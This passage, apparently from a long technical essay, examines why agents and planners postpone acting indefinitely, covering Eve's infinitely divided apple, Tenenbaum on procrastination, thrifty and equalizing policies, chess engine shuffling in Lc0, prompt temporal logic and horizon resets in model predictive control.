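Another answer is to choose a stopping time in advance and keep to it. Arntzenius and colleagues examine this with a story about Eve. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden, and she cares more about staying than about any amount of apple. Satan asks her to consider one piece at a time. Whatever she does about the others, she gets more apple by taking this one, and a single piece never makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled.

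If Eve chooses all her pieces in one decision, Satan's reasoning fails, though it would be sound in a finite case. For example, someone with finitely many outfits and a pair of green trousers that improves all of them should wear the trousers, because some outfit is best and the best one must include them. Eve has no best selection, so she can reject Satan's argument and take, say, a million pieces.

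If she decides piece by piece, the result depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can irrevocably commit to stopping after a million pieces, she is back in the earlier position. A mere resolution won't help, because when she reaches piece 1,000,001 she will have every reason to take it. If she is also sure that taking a piece won't affect her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece and lose the Garden. They attribute the loss to her "inability to self bind", not to irrationality.

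An agent deciding when to press the button is slightly better off than Eve. If it is sure that it will never press later, it has a good reason to press now, whereas Eve should take the next piece even if she is sure that she will take all the rest. But a resolution to press at step 7 has the same weakness as Eve's resolution to stop, because when step 7 comes, pressing at step 8 is worth more. The agent needs something besides the resolution to make it press anyway.

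The founder of a charity can set a termination date for its trustees. Capital Research Center (1998) discusses the Julius Rosenwald Fund and the Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust as charities that had such a date, and the Jacobs Family Foundation as one that based its date on the lifetimes of heirs. If the founder makes the date legally binding, later trustees cannot postpone it to gain another year of growth.

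Commitment stops the agent from postponing, but it doesn't help the agent choose when to stop. *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, an essay on a version of Donald's problem, starts with an agent that knows it is deterministic. The agent's first decision fixes its entire future, so in effect it chooses a whole plan. It still has to turn down an advantageous deal at some point, and by doing so it gives up arbitrarily much. In the coin game, an agent that commits to a hundred flips has a definite stopping time but is almost as sure of ruin as one that never stops.

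Pollock later came to think that there is often no best plan. In Pollock's *Against Optimality*, a robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Office 1 is easier to reach, so going there is better than going to office 2. But going to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than just going to office 1, and going to office 1 and then recharging is better still. Almost any plan has a rival with a higher expected value, because a planner can nearly always add something useful to the rival. Pollock concludes that agents should choose plans rather than single acts, but that they cannot do this by looking for the optimal plan.

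In his alternative, an agent adopts a good overall plan and improves it when it finds a better one. This seems sensible for a delivery robot, but an agent with a bottle of EverBetter Wine would never drink it, because moving the date back by a day always improves the plan. The agent also needs a rule for when to stop improving the plan.

### Whether any single choice was wrong

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if each of an agent's choices is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticizing the agent. They reject a separate rule for whole sequences of choices because, they argue, people only ever face particular decisions and such a rule would not motivate them. Tenenbaum argues instead, in *The Vice of Procrastination*, that a long pursuit can be irrational as a whole even if no momentary choice within it was irrational.

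Tenenbaum's example is someone who wants to write a novel about as good as they can manage. The writer has no deadline and doesn't need to work any particular number of mornings. On almost any morning they would rather do something else, and skipping one morning won't stop them from finishing the novel. But skipping every morning will, and they would rather work at every opportunity than have no novel. Tenenbaum argues that each missed morning is defensible, but that a writer who never changes their mind, meets no unexpected obstacle and still produces no novel has failed to take the means to their own end.

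He does not ask the writer to find the best schedule. Some sets of choices are acceptable, meaning that no rational person who had picked one would regret it, and others are clearly unacceptable. A writer who has finished a decent novel may realise that five more minutes with the newspaper one Sunday would have done no harm, but that is hardly a reason for regret. There is a vague region between the acceptable and unacceptable sets, and people procrastinate by drifting through it without noticing.

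A writer who notices the drift can adopt an intermediate policy, such as writing two pages a day or working from nine to seven. If the policy is strict, following it will sometimes be foolish, for example when a friend is taken to hospital during writing hours. If it allows unspecified exceptions, the writer can gradually abandon it by making one exception after another. Tenenbaum thinks that following such a policy well takes a skill he calls practical judgment, and that procrastination is the lack of that skill.

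Critics have questioned several parts of this account:

- Andreou doubts that every moment was innocent. A person who turns on the oven is making a cake at that moment, even if the kitchen then burns down. In the same way, a person reading the newspaper may at that moment be frittering away their life, and be irrational for that reason.
- Mayr (2023), in *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*, considers a writer who wastes the early weeks watching football, then adopts a better policy and finishes the book. On Tenenbaum's account this writer was rational throughout. Mayr finds it more natural to say that the writer was irrational at first and later put it right. He also asks how a principle can guide a choice if the agent can tell only in hindsight whether it complied.
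- Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, asks why it should be irrational to prefer always postponing to finishing, given that Tenenbaum's theory places almost no limits on what people may want.

Haase's question does not help the agent at the kiln, which wants bricks and gets none. Mayr's is harder to answer, and harder still when the agent has no last day. When a writer dies, we can see that there is no novel. An immortal agent never reaches a point where it has failed, because it could always still press at the next step, so we can never judge it by how things turn out. Andreou's suggestion is more useful for a planner that runs on a fixed rule. Anyone who can read the rule can see at the first step that the agent is postponing forever, and can replace the rule.

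### Leaving the date to chance

An agent can also let a random process decide when it stops. For the button that pays *t*, it could toss a fair coin until it lands heads, then press at step 2ᵏ, where *k* is the number of tosses. The chance of pressing is 1/2 at step 2, 1/4 at step 4, 1/8 at step 8, and so on. The agent is certain to press eventually, and each possibility adds 1 to the expected payoff, which is therefore infinite and higher than the payoff from pressing at any fixed step.

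Once the agent has drawn a number, it would rather draw again. If it draws step 4, for example, its payoff is 4, which is less than the infinite expected payoff of another draw. The same is true of any number, so the agent will draw forever unless something binds it to the first result. Doubling every stopping time also gives a better lottery, which pays twice as much however the coin lands. Comparing expected payoffs doesn't show this improvement, because both are infinite.

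If the payoff for stopping at time t is 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, any lottery over stopping times has an expected payoff below 1, so some fixed time does better.

Suppose the agent in the coin game quits with probability 1/3 before each flip. Its expected payoff is again infinite, so by that measure this rule beats any fixed number of flips. The agent leaves with its original stake one time in three, with nothing half the time, and with a gain only one time in six. This is safer than committing to a hundred flips, but the infinite expectation comes from enormous prizes that the agent will almost never win.

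### Ruling out the troublesome payoffs

A more drastic answer is to deny that a rational agent could value things this way. If utility, the measure of how much an outcome is worth to an agent, has an upper bound, the coin game cannot keep improving at the same rate. Suppose winnings above 100 are worth no more than 100. The agent should then stop at 81, after four heads, because another flip offers an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worth only 50.

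Someone has to set the bound, and a high one gives little protection. With a cap of a million, the agent should stop after twelve heads, which it will see about once in 4,096 games. It therefore almost always ends up with nothing, even though it is playing correctly by its own standard.

Arntzenius and colleagues call the exclusion of such cases a "craven line of retreat" and would accept it only as a last resort. They describe a man, Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for even a tiny chance of a longer life, if the extension was long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function can represent them.

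Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that refusing a bound also has drawbacks. They call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormously better. They argue that reckless theories conflict with very plausible principles and value any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, above any certain finite payoff. Ms C reasons similarly about her extra 0.000007. The alternative is timidity, which can mean passing up an enormous gain to avoid a slight extra risk. An agent with a cap of 100 on its winnings is timid in this way, since it would not risk its 81 on another flip even if heads paid a billion. Both attitudes have problems, but if someone intends to build the agent, a timid one will at least stop playing.

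Bounding the payoff is not enough to remove the problem, as the button that pays 1 − (1/2)ᵗ shows. There must also be a highest payoff that the agent can reach. A designer could arrange this by treating all payoffs above 0.99 as equal, so that the agent gains nothing by waiting beyond step 7. But the agent would also lose nothing by waiting, so it might still never press the button.

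## When acting now and acting later have the same value

An agent can postpone forever when waiting looks just as good as acting. Suppose the kiln has room for only one brick and already holds the clay for it. The agent can "finish", which earns 1 and ends the task, or "wait", which earns 0 and changes nothing. Delay carries no penalty, so finishing at step 1,000 earns as much as finishing at step 0, and only an agent that never finishes does worse. Every finishing time is therefore optimal, whereas payoffs that keep growing have no best time to act.

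Let V be the most that any policy can earn from this situation. Finishing earns 1. Waiting earns nothing now and leaves the agent where it was, with V still to come. So

V = max(1, V).

No policy can earn more than 1, so V is 1 and both actions are rated 1. A planner that takes any top-rated action may therefore wait, find the same two ratings at the next step, and wait again. It can keep waiting forever and earn 0, even though every rating correctly measured what it could still earn.

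The equation also has too many solutions. For example, V = 5 satisfies it, since max(1, 5) is 5. A planner that starts with an estimate of 5 will never correct it by updating with the equation, and will rate waiting above finishing. *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (2021), which studies games where one player tries to reach a target, identifies the true value as the smallest solution. Here a planner can find it by starting from 0, because the first update gives 1 and later updates change nothing. In larger problems, the estimate may be too high for a whole group of situations in which the agent can circulate forever. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) calls such a group "bloated", and shows that a group that is not bloated contains at least one situation where a top-rated choice leads out, though staying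 may be rated just as highly.

The agent's choice then depends on how it breaks ties. If its program lists "wait" first and takes the first top-rated action, it never finishes. If it tosses a fair coin at each step, it waits one step on average.

Choosing actions at random works much less well when the target is further away. Suppose it is 20 moves away along a corridor. At each point, one action moves the agent a step forward and two move it a step back (or, at the start, leave it where it is). The agent can always recover from a step back, so V is 1 everywhere and all three actions tie. Choosing among them at random takes about 6.3 million moves on average to reach the target. *The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) gives the general reason for the tie: situations that an agent can move between with certainty all have the same best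 chance of reaching the target. The agent therefore can't tell from V whether it is getting closer.

### Why it is not enough to give up no value

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage found that an optimal policy needs more than top-rated actions. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) traces the result to their 1965 work and to later work by Maitra and Sudderth. A policy is "thrifty" if none of its actions gives up any value, and "equalizing" if the value still outstanding shrinks to zero as the agent goes on. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) states that, for an agent trying to reach a target before it is too late, a policy is optimal if and only if it is both thrifty and equalizing.

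The reasoning is a matter of bookkeeping. Under a thrifty policy, what the agent has collected after n steps and what it could still collect add up, on average, to the V it started with:

expected reward so far + expected V after n steps = V at the start.

The agent never collects any part of V that stays outstanding forever. Every policy for finish-or-wait is thrifty because neither action lowers the total, but policies differ in how much they leave outstanding.

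| Policy | Chance of having finished after ten steps | Value outstanding in the long run | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |
| Finish with probability 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, and so on | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third agent might finish at any step, but it has a 50% chance of never finishing because it becomes less likely to act over time.

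The test also shows why growing payoffs are a harder problem. If the button pays 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, the agent can always get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting longer, so V is 1 at every step. Pressing always pays slightly less than 1, so the only thrifty policy is to wait forever. That policy is not equalizing, so no policy passes the test.

Planners can often ignore the second condition because discounting ensures it. If rewards are bounded, the discounted value still outstanding after n steps shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the agent does, so choosing top-rated actions is enough. David Blackwell studied problems with and without discounting. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, summarises Blackwell's paper on undiscounted problems in which no reward is negative. An example in the paper shows that his results for discounted problems do not carry over in general. Martin Puterman's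 textbook *Markov Decision Processes*, which calls thrifty choices "conserving", also treats the undiscounted case separately.

When no reward is negative, a simpler check uses the value of the policy that the agent will actually follow. If the agent could never gain by departing from that policy for one step and then returning to it, the policy is optimal. "Always wait" fails this check because its value is 0 and finishing would earn 1. The planner at the full kiln missed this because, like the agent in the opening case, it rated waiting by the value of a policy it never followed.

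### Journeys that never arrive

The same trouble appears when an agent minimises costs. In a stochastic shortest-path problem, each step has a cost until the agent reaches a target. The agent's moves may have random results, and it tries to minimise the expected total cost. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) follows the formulation by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, who call a policy "proper" if it is certain to reach the target from any starting point and "improper" otherwise.

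An improper policy can look attractive if some loop has zero cost. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) describes how an agent can stay in such a loop without adding to its total cost and never reach its goal.

Suppose a ship must pay 1 to enter a harbour but can circle outside for free. If J is its lowest possible cost, then J = min(1, J), and every number from 0 to 1 is a solution. The ship is worse off than the agent at the full kiln because its options are not tied. Circling forever costs 0 and docking costs 1, so a ship that minimises cost should never dock. Whoever set the task presumably wanted the ship to dock, but the costs don't reflect that.

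One remedy is to compare only proper policies. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2017) shows that, if the cost per step is bounded, the lowest cost among proper policies is the largest solution of the equation within a suitable class. For the ship, this lowest cost is 1, the cost of docking.

The more usual remedy is to give every step a cost. If circling burns fuel worth 0.01 a step, the equation becomes J = min(1, 0.01 + J), whose only solution is 1, so the ship should dock at once. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (2026) states the standard theorem with three conditions: the problem is finite, at least one policy is proper, and every improper policy has an infinite expected cost from at least one starting point. The equation then has a single solution, and a planner that always takes a top-rated action is optimal. The paper applies this to the ordering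 of lessons that build on one another, where every feasible policy is proper, so the tie between finishing and waiting forever cannot arise.

### How large a penalty for delay should be

A step cost also makes finishing better than waiting in the finish-or-wait problem. If each wait has a cost c > 0, then V = max(1, V − c), whose only solution is V = 1. Waiting is worth 1 − c, which is less than the 1 from finishing. Discounting has the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting is worth 0.99 and finishing is still worth 1. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* explains why discounting helps by turning a discounted problem into a shortest-path problem in which every policy is proper. If γ is the probability of continuing after each step, no policy can go on forever.

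This assumes that the planner's estimates are accurate. With γ = 0.99, finishing now is worth only 0.01 more than waiting a step, so a planner that overrates waiting by 0.02 will wait. If the error changes from step to step, the agent will probably still finish soon. But a planner that uses a fixed formula or a trained network tends to make the same error in the same situation, and waiting doesn't change the situation, so the agent may keep waiting indefinitely.

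The error can also compound. Suppose the planner computes each new estimate of V from the last one and adds 0.02 too much whenever it evaluates waiting. Starting from 1, the estimate rises to 1.01, then to about 1.02, and eventually settles at 2, twice the most any policy can earn.

A heavier penalty would withstand larger errors, but it would also make the agent rush. Suppose a careful route takes 100 steps and succeeds 99 per cent of the time, while a hasty one takes 10 steps and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A designer who cares only about success wants the careful route. An agent with a step cost will choose it only if the cost is below about 0.00044, and an agent with a discount factor will choose it only if γ is above about 0.9995. At those settings, one step of waiting lowers the value by less than 0.0005. The penalty has to be larger than the planner's errors but smaller than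 the differences the designer cares about between routes, and it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

A deadline avoids this difficulty as long as both routes fit within it. If finishing is worth 1 up to step 100 and nothing afterwards, then at step 100 the agent has to choose between 1 and 0, and even a crude planner can tell these apart. Before that step, though, the deadline gives it no reason to act. If the goal action can fail, the agent has some reason to start early, but it may be slight. Suppose each attempt succeeds nine times in ten and the agent can make one attempt per step. With ten steps left, waiting for a step lowers its chance of success by less than one in a billion. With three steps left, waiting lowers it by 0.009, and with two left, by 0.09. A planner with errors of about 0.01 might therefore do nothing until two steps are left, and would then fail one time in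 a hundred, when starting earlier could have prevented most of those failures.

#### Breaking the tie by progress

The agent can also keep its preferences as they are and break ties more carefully. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) derives a rule from how a planner computes V. In the corridor, the planner starts with a value of 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly updates all the values. The point next to the target reaches 1 at the first update, the point before it at the second, and so on. For each point, the planner records the action that was best when the value first reached its final level, and keeps that action even if others tie with it later. Each such action leads to a point that reached 1 sooner, so the agent arrives in 20 moves instead of 6.3 million. At the full kiln, finishing is worth 1 at the first update and waiting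 is worth 0, so the agent finishes.

Games with infinitely many positions need a different safeguard. *Optimal Strategies in Infinite-state Stochastic Reachability Games* (2011) calls play "lazy" when the player's current plan can no longer guarantee any chance of winning, although the position's value is still above zero. The player then switches to a new plan that secures at least half of that value. As before, the player makes only moves that preserve value.

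Both rules rely on a record of progress separate from V, which a planner that has learned only to estimate V does not have.

### Chess engines that put off a win

Some chess engines are planners of this kind. AlphaZero, as Silver (2017) describes it, learns by playing against itself and scores each game by its final position, so a win in 130 moves counts as much as a win in 30. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source engine based on the same approach, became known for "shuffling", or moving pieces about in a won position without making progress toward the win.

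The chess engine Lc0 could pass over checkmate. The release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lc0* record a change that made the engine play any checkmate it sees, where "before it could play other good move". This was a choice between finishing and waiting, since the other good move also kept the win. Waiting was not a mistake by the engine's own standard, but every extra move is another chance to misjudge a position and lose the win.

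The same release added an experimental setting that treated longer lines of play as more like draws, which is effectively discounting. The developers removed it in version 0.26 because they had found no reliable use for it.

Su, in *Lc0 ... the GOOD and the BAD*, suggested instead that the engine break ties by picking the shortest solution when all were equally winning. The developers built something similar in version 0.25, released in April 2020, which supports a "moves left head", an extra output of the neural network that predicts how much longer the game will last. In Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), they hoped it would make the search "take the shorter route towards winning" and so reduce shuffling. They also hoped that using it in training games would teach the network itself to shuffle less. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt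 implementation* (2023), it is simple to train the network to predict extra quantities like this from the games it already plays against itself.

The search can use the prediction to give a small bonus to moves that shorten a win or lengthen a loss. The bonus grows with the number of moves saved, up to a cap. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists a cap of 0.03, on a scale where a draw is 0 and a win is 1, and a threshold of 0.80 that the score must exceed before the bonus applies. The engine will therefore give up at most about three percentage points of winning chance, measured against a draw, for speed. It does not hurry when the result is still in doubt. This is a sensible way to set the size of the bonus, though it still leaves the engine open to errors above 0.03.

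Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* explains that version 0.26 came with a suitable network but a threshold of 1.0, so the bonus initially had no effect unless users changed the settings. Version 0.28 brought new default settings in August 2021, as Bandihole announced in *Lc0.28 released*. Version 0.30 raised the threshold from 0 to 0.8.

There is little evidence about the bonus's effect. Richardson (2021), in *Lc0 Game Length*, wrote that it did not seem to make Lc0 stronger but tended to reduce its "trolling" in endgames. This is one user's impression, but it is what one would expect, since winning sooner does not improve the results of an engine that would have won anyway.

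Lothar passed on results on a German chess forum from 100-game matches between Lc0 and another engine, Stockfish 11. Five versions of Lc0 with moves-left settings scored between 50.5 and 54.5 points, and an older version without them scored 48.5. The best of the five was rated 3529 and the older version 3486, each with a margin of error of about 32. These ranges overlap and the versions used different networks, so the matches cannot show that the bonus helped. The results also omit game length, which the bonus was meant to change.

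#### The fifty-move rule as a deadline

Chess limits delay through the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. An engine that predicts the draw has a reason to stop moving pieces back and forth, but it may just push a pawn, which restarts the count. The count can restart at most 126 times, because each of the 16 pawns can move at most six times and there can be at most 30 captures. If players always claim the draw, no game can exceed 127 × 50 = 6,350 moves.

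A deadline affects only a planner that takes it into account. Kappe's *Leela endgame training?* describes Ender, a network that trains only on endgames. Its evaluations improved most when a tenth of the training positions began with the fifty-move count already at a random point. Its scores for drawn endgames then moved towards zero, to perhaps 0.2 instead of 2.5.

Even an engine that tracks the fifty-move count may react too late. If the next capture is 30 moves away and the search detects the coming draw only 20 moves ahead, the engine can no longer save the win. A similar problem may explain a report in the forum thread *Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela*. According to the post, Lc0 often reached totally won endgames against the older engine Fruit and then let them run into fifty-move draws. The post attributes 95 per cent of these cases to Lc0's failure to convert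 what it calls "K+R vs. R" endgames. This leaves open whether Lc0 valued early and late wins equally or could not find the winning moves.

Lc0's developers have also dealt with loops more directly. Since version 0.26.2, the search has by default counted a position that occurs twice as a draw, although the rules of chess require three occurrences. At the full kiln, the same rule would rate "wait" at 0 because waiting leads back to the same situation. The rule does not prevent shuffling through positions that are all new.

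When few pieces are left, the engine can look up the result in a tablebase, a table of solved endgames. An optional setting limits it to the winning moves that lead soonest to a capture or pawn move. Like the action recorded at the first successful update, such a move guarantees progress, though the Leela Chess Zero project warns that playing this way is faster but not necessarily optimal.

### Requirements that no finite delay violates

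Designers sometimes give a system a requirement, such as "eventually press the button", instead of a reward. They often write such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which *Refinement Proofs in Rust Using Ghost Locks* (2023) traces to Pnueli's 1977 work. In LTL, "always p" means that p holds in every state from now on, and "eventually p" means that p holds in at least one of them.

A single bad state violates an "always" requirement, but no finite delay violates "eventually press", because the agent could still press at the next step. An agent that only makes sure the requirement stays achievable can therefore wait at every step. It is thrifty in Dubins and Savage's sense, and it fails in the same way as the agent at the full kiln.

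LTL cannot limit how long an "eventually" may take, as *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) points out. Prompt-LTL extends LTL with an operator, "prompt-eventually", that sets a limit. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) defines the operator as requiring the condition to hold within the next k steps, for a bound k. The formal definition in *Prompt Delay* (2016) also counts the present step, so with k = 3 the agent can press now or at any of the next three steps.

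The difference is clearest for tasks that repeat. Suppose a kiln must eventually produce a brick for every order it receives. If the first order takes one step, the second takes two, and so on without end, every customer eventually gets a brick, so the ordinary requirement holds. The prompt version fails because no single k is a large enough limit for every order.

For a task that comes only once, the prompt version adds little until someone chooses k, since an agent that presses at step one billion satisfies it with k equal to one billion. Once k is fixed, an observer who has seen no press by step k knows that the agent has failed. An agent that keeps the requirement achievable must therefore press by step k. Tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to press was good enough for "eventually", but it can miss a fixed deadline. With k = 9, the agent has ten chances to press (steps 0 to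 9) and misses them all with probability 1/1,024.

Sometimes the agent cannot meet a bound of k steps on its own. When several processes share a machine, a scheduler decides which runs next, and it may hold one back for any length of time. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* therefore considers these requirements only for schedulers that give every process a turn within some bound. The agent must also count k from a fixed step, because if it restarts the count at every step, it always has k steps left.

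## Planners that replan and keep moving their deadline

Planners that work in a changing world usually replan after each step. They measure the current state, find the best sequence of actions over a horizon of h steps, apply the first action, discard the rest, and repeat. Engineers call this model predictive control, and Fink (2021) describes the standard loop in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*.

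Replanning lets a planner correct its mistakes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of a cart that must stop short of a wall that may be moving. The cart applies only the first acceleration in its plan, then updates its forecast of the wall and plans again. It plans only from the situations it meets, so it doesn't have to work out in advance what to do in every possible situation.

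The drawback of a moving horizon is that the end of the plan never gets closer. At every step, the planner resets its horizon to a fixed h steps from the present, so it always has h steps left.

### A two-step window that never closes

Hutter illustrates the problem with an agent that receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, where k is the cycle in which it first acts. Suppose the agent looks two cycles ahead (h = 2). At each cycle, it compares acting now with waiting one cycle and then acting.

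| Cycle | Act now | Wait, then act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.9901 |

In each cycle, the best plan is "wait, then act". The agent waits, replans in the next cycle, and finds that the same plan is best, so it never collects the reward.

Hutter's immortal agent also earns no reward, but it plans to wait forever. The agent with the two-cycle window always plans to act at the next cycle, and it would have earned a reward if it had followed any one of its plans to the end. The plan it made at cycle 1, for example, would have earned it 0.5.

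With a longer window, such as h = 50, the agent still never acts, because it always plans to act 49 cycles from now. With a window of h = 1, it considers no later cycles, so it acts as soon as acting gives any reward, at cycle 2.

### A robot planner that stalled near its goal

A moving deadline can delay an agent even when waiting brings no gain. Suppose an agent is one metre from its goal and could get there in a single step, but it plans five steps ahead and scores a plan only by how far from the goal it ends, so every plan that ends at the goal gets the same score. If the agent picks the plan that spreads the journey evenly, its first step covers a fifth of the distance. It then replans with five new steps, and its next step covers a fifth of what is left. After ten steps it still has about 11 centimetres to go.

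In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) found a failure of this kind in a planner they had built, and named it "horizon-reset procrastination". LePlanner controls simulated robots from camera images. It uses a world model, a neural network trained to predict how actions will change a scene. The world model reduces each image to 192 numbers, and the distance to the goal is the average squared difference between the numbers for a predicted scene and those for a picture of the goal. LePlanner itself is a second network that proposes a plan of five blocks with five actions each, runs the plan through the world model, and revises it three times.

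Bansal and colleagues tested it on four tasks:

- In PushT, a small pusher has to move a T-shaped object into a target position.
- In Reacher, a simulated arm has to bend its joints to target angles.
- In TwoRoom, an agent has to go through a doorway to a target.
- In OGBench Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube to a target position.

Each test had 50 trials. The goal was 25 actions away, the length of one full plan, and the robot could take up to 50 actions.

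They first trained LePlanner mainly to minimise the distance to the goal at the end of the plan. On PushT, it succeeded in 88 per cent of trials when it carried out each plan in full, but in only 52 per cent when it replanned after every block. More frequent replanning should not make a planner worse, so they suspected a bug. They ruled out several explanations before changing the objective. The gap persisted with other random seeds and in a test that did not rely on the world model's predictions. Giving the robot 200 actions instead of 50 left its success rate at about 50 per cent.

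The plans themselves revealed the cause. Even with the goal only one block away, the predicted distance was smallest at block 5. For such a goal, Bansal and colleagues compared a plan that put off arriving with one that arrived at once and stayed:

| Plan | Distance after blocks 1 to 5 | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts off arriving | 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023, 0.014 | 0.0140 | 0.1056 |
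| Arrives and stays | 0.015, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015, 0.014 | 0.0140 | 0.0221 |

Lower scores are better. Measured only by the final distance, the plans tie, so nothing in that measure taught LePlanner to hurry.

They also measured how the distance D changed from one replan to the next under the original objective. It followed roughly

next D = 0.579 × D + 0.041.

Each replan removes about 42 per cent of the remaining distance but adds 0.041 back. These effects balance at a distance D of 0.041/0.421, or about 0.097. The robot starts at 0.491 and is at about 0.099 after ten replans, so extra time hardly helps. Bansal and colleagues infer from the success rates that the balance point lies outside the success zone, though they did not check this by converting the distance into pixels.

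#### Scoring arrival at the right time

Their replacement, the "arrival-and-hold" objective, takes its deadlines from recorded behaviour. For each training example, they pick a moment in a recording and use the image q blocks later as the goal, with q between 1 and 5, so the goal is known to be reachable in q blocks. The score is the distance to the goal after block q, plus half the average distance over any remaining blocks. LePlanner never receives q as an input, so it has to learn to estimate from the images how soon it can arrive.

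| Planner on PushT | Success when replanning after every block | Success when carrying out the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| Search that samples thousands of plans | 34% | 90% |
| LePlanner, original objective | 52% | 88% |
| LePlanner, arrival-and-hold | 94% | 88% |

The change from 52 to 94 per cent, or 21 of the 50 trials, is far larger than the eight percentage points that Bansal and colleagues treat as possible noise. The remaining gap between 94 and 88 per cent could be noise. Their headline figure of 98 per cent is less reliable because it comes from one set of trials chosen from eleven. Success across the eleven sets ranged from 88 to 100 per cent and averaged 94.5. The search planner shows the same pattern as the original LePlanner, but more strongly. The paper diagnoses the cause only for LePlanner.

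They also removed or varied parts of the design to see what mattered:

- Changing the weight on staying at the goal made no detectable difference to success. Scoring arrival at block q was the whole cure. The staying term did reduce drifting after arrival, but the drift was too small to cause failures on this task.
- The original objective included a small term for the distance along the way. Without it, success when replanning after every block fell to 18 per cent, so the term had been partly holding the problem in check.
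- Removing a penalty on unusual actions left success unchanged at about 50 per cent, but the share of actions unlike those in the recordings rose from 19 to 65 per cent.

Rewarding immediate progress would have been a cruder fix, because a planner that had to make progress at every step would never take a necessary detour. In PushT, the pusher often has to move around the object before it can push, and in the paper's example episodes the first two or three replans do not move the object.

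This is good evidence that moving deadlines can cause an implemented planner to fail. The failure is milder than in Hutter's example, since the robot gets close to its goal and then stalls. The comparison of objectives covers only PushT. With arrival-and-hold and replanning after every block, LePlanner succeeded in every trial of Reacher and TwoRoom and in 82 per cent of trials on the cube task.

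### Cures from control engineering

Control engineers have several ways to stop a planner from putting things off as its horizon moves, but only some of them work for Hutter's agent with its two-cycle window.

| Change to the agent | When it acts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0 |
| Every plan must end with the goal action taken | Never | 0 |
| Each wait costs 0.01 | Cycle 10 | 0.9, minus 0.09 for waiting |
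| The deadline stays at cycle 10 | Cycle 10 | 0.9 |
| Keep the old plan unless a new one is better | Never | 0 |
| Keep the old plan unless a new one is better by at least 0.01 | Cycle 10 | 0.9 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | Cycle 5 | 0.8 |

#### Terminal costs and constraints

A terminal cost penalises a plan according to the state it ends in, and a terminal constraint rules out plans that end in the wrong state. Lee shows why a planner may need one of these. Suppose a quantity x should be zero but grows by 20 per cent at each step unless the planner pushes it back. The planner looks one step ahead and counts the cost of the present x and of pushing, but not the cost of the resulting x. Pushing adds to the total it counts without reducing any other part of it, so the planner never pushes. Starting from 1, x exceeds 6 after ten steps.

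Now add a terminal cost with weight s on the resulting x, and let r be the weight on the cost of pushing. The planner's best push multiplies x by

1.2 × r/(r + s).

With r = 1 and s = 1, x shrinks by 40 per cent per step, but with r = 1 and s = 0.1 it grows by 9 per cent. The planner brings x under control only if s is more than 0.2 times r. Lee warns that this threshold is not a general rule, and that a large arbitrary penalty at the end of the plan does not replace a proof.

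The usual proof requires each plan to end in a region where a safe way to continue is known. After carrying out the first step, the planner can keep the rest of its old plan and add one step of that known continuation. If the terminal cost is high enough to cover the added step, this extended plan costs no more than the old plan minus the cost of the step just taken. The planner's new choice must be at least as good, so the predicted cost falls at every step by at least the cost of that step. If every step taken while away from the goal has a cost, the planner cannot stay at a distance from it forever.

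This explains why a terminal constraint alone doesn't make Hutter's agent act. The plan "wait, then act" ends with the goal action, and waiting has no cost, so the agent can meet the constraint at every cycle without acting. A reliable planner needs costs both along the way and at the end. Lee's planner had only the first, and LePlanner's original objective had the second but very little of the first.

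The proof also assumes an accurate model, and the constraint can be too strict. As Fink notes, a smaller terminal region leaves fewer starting points from which the planner can find an acceptable plan. If every plan must end exactly at the goal, a planner more than h steps away has no acceptable plan.

#### A horizon that shrinks

A planner can instead fix its deadline and look ahead one fewer step each time it replans. This works because the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal for the time that remains. If the agent planned at cycle 1 to act at cycle 10, at cycle 9 it still has the same reasons to act at cycle 10, and at cycle 10 it has no later cycle to postpone to.

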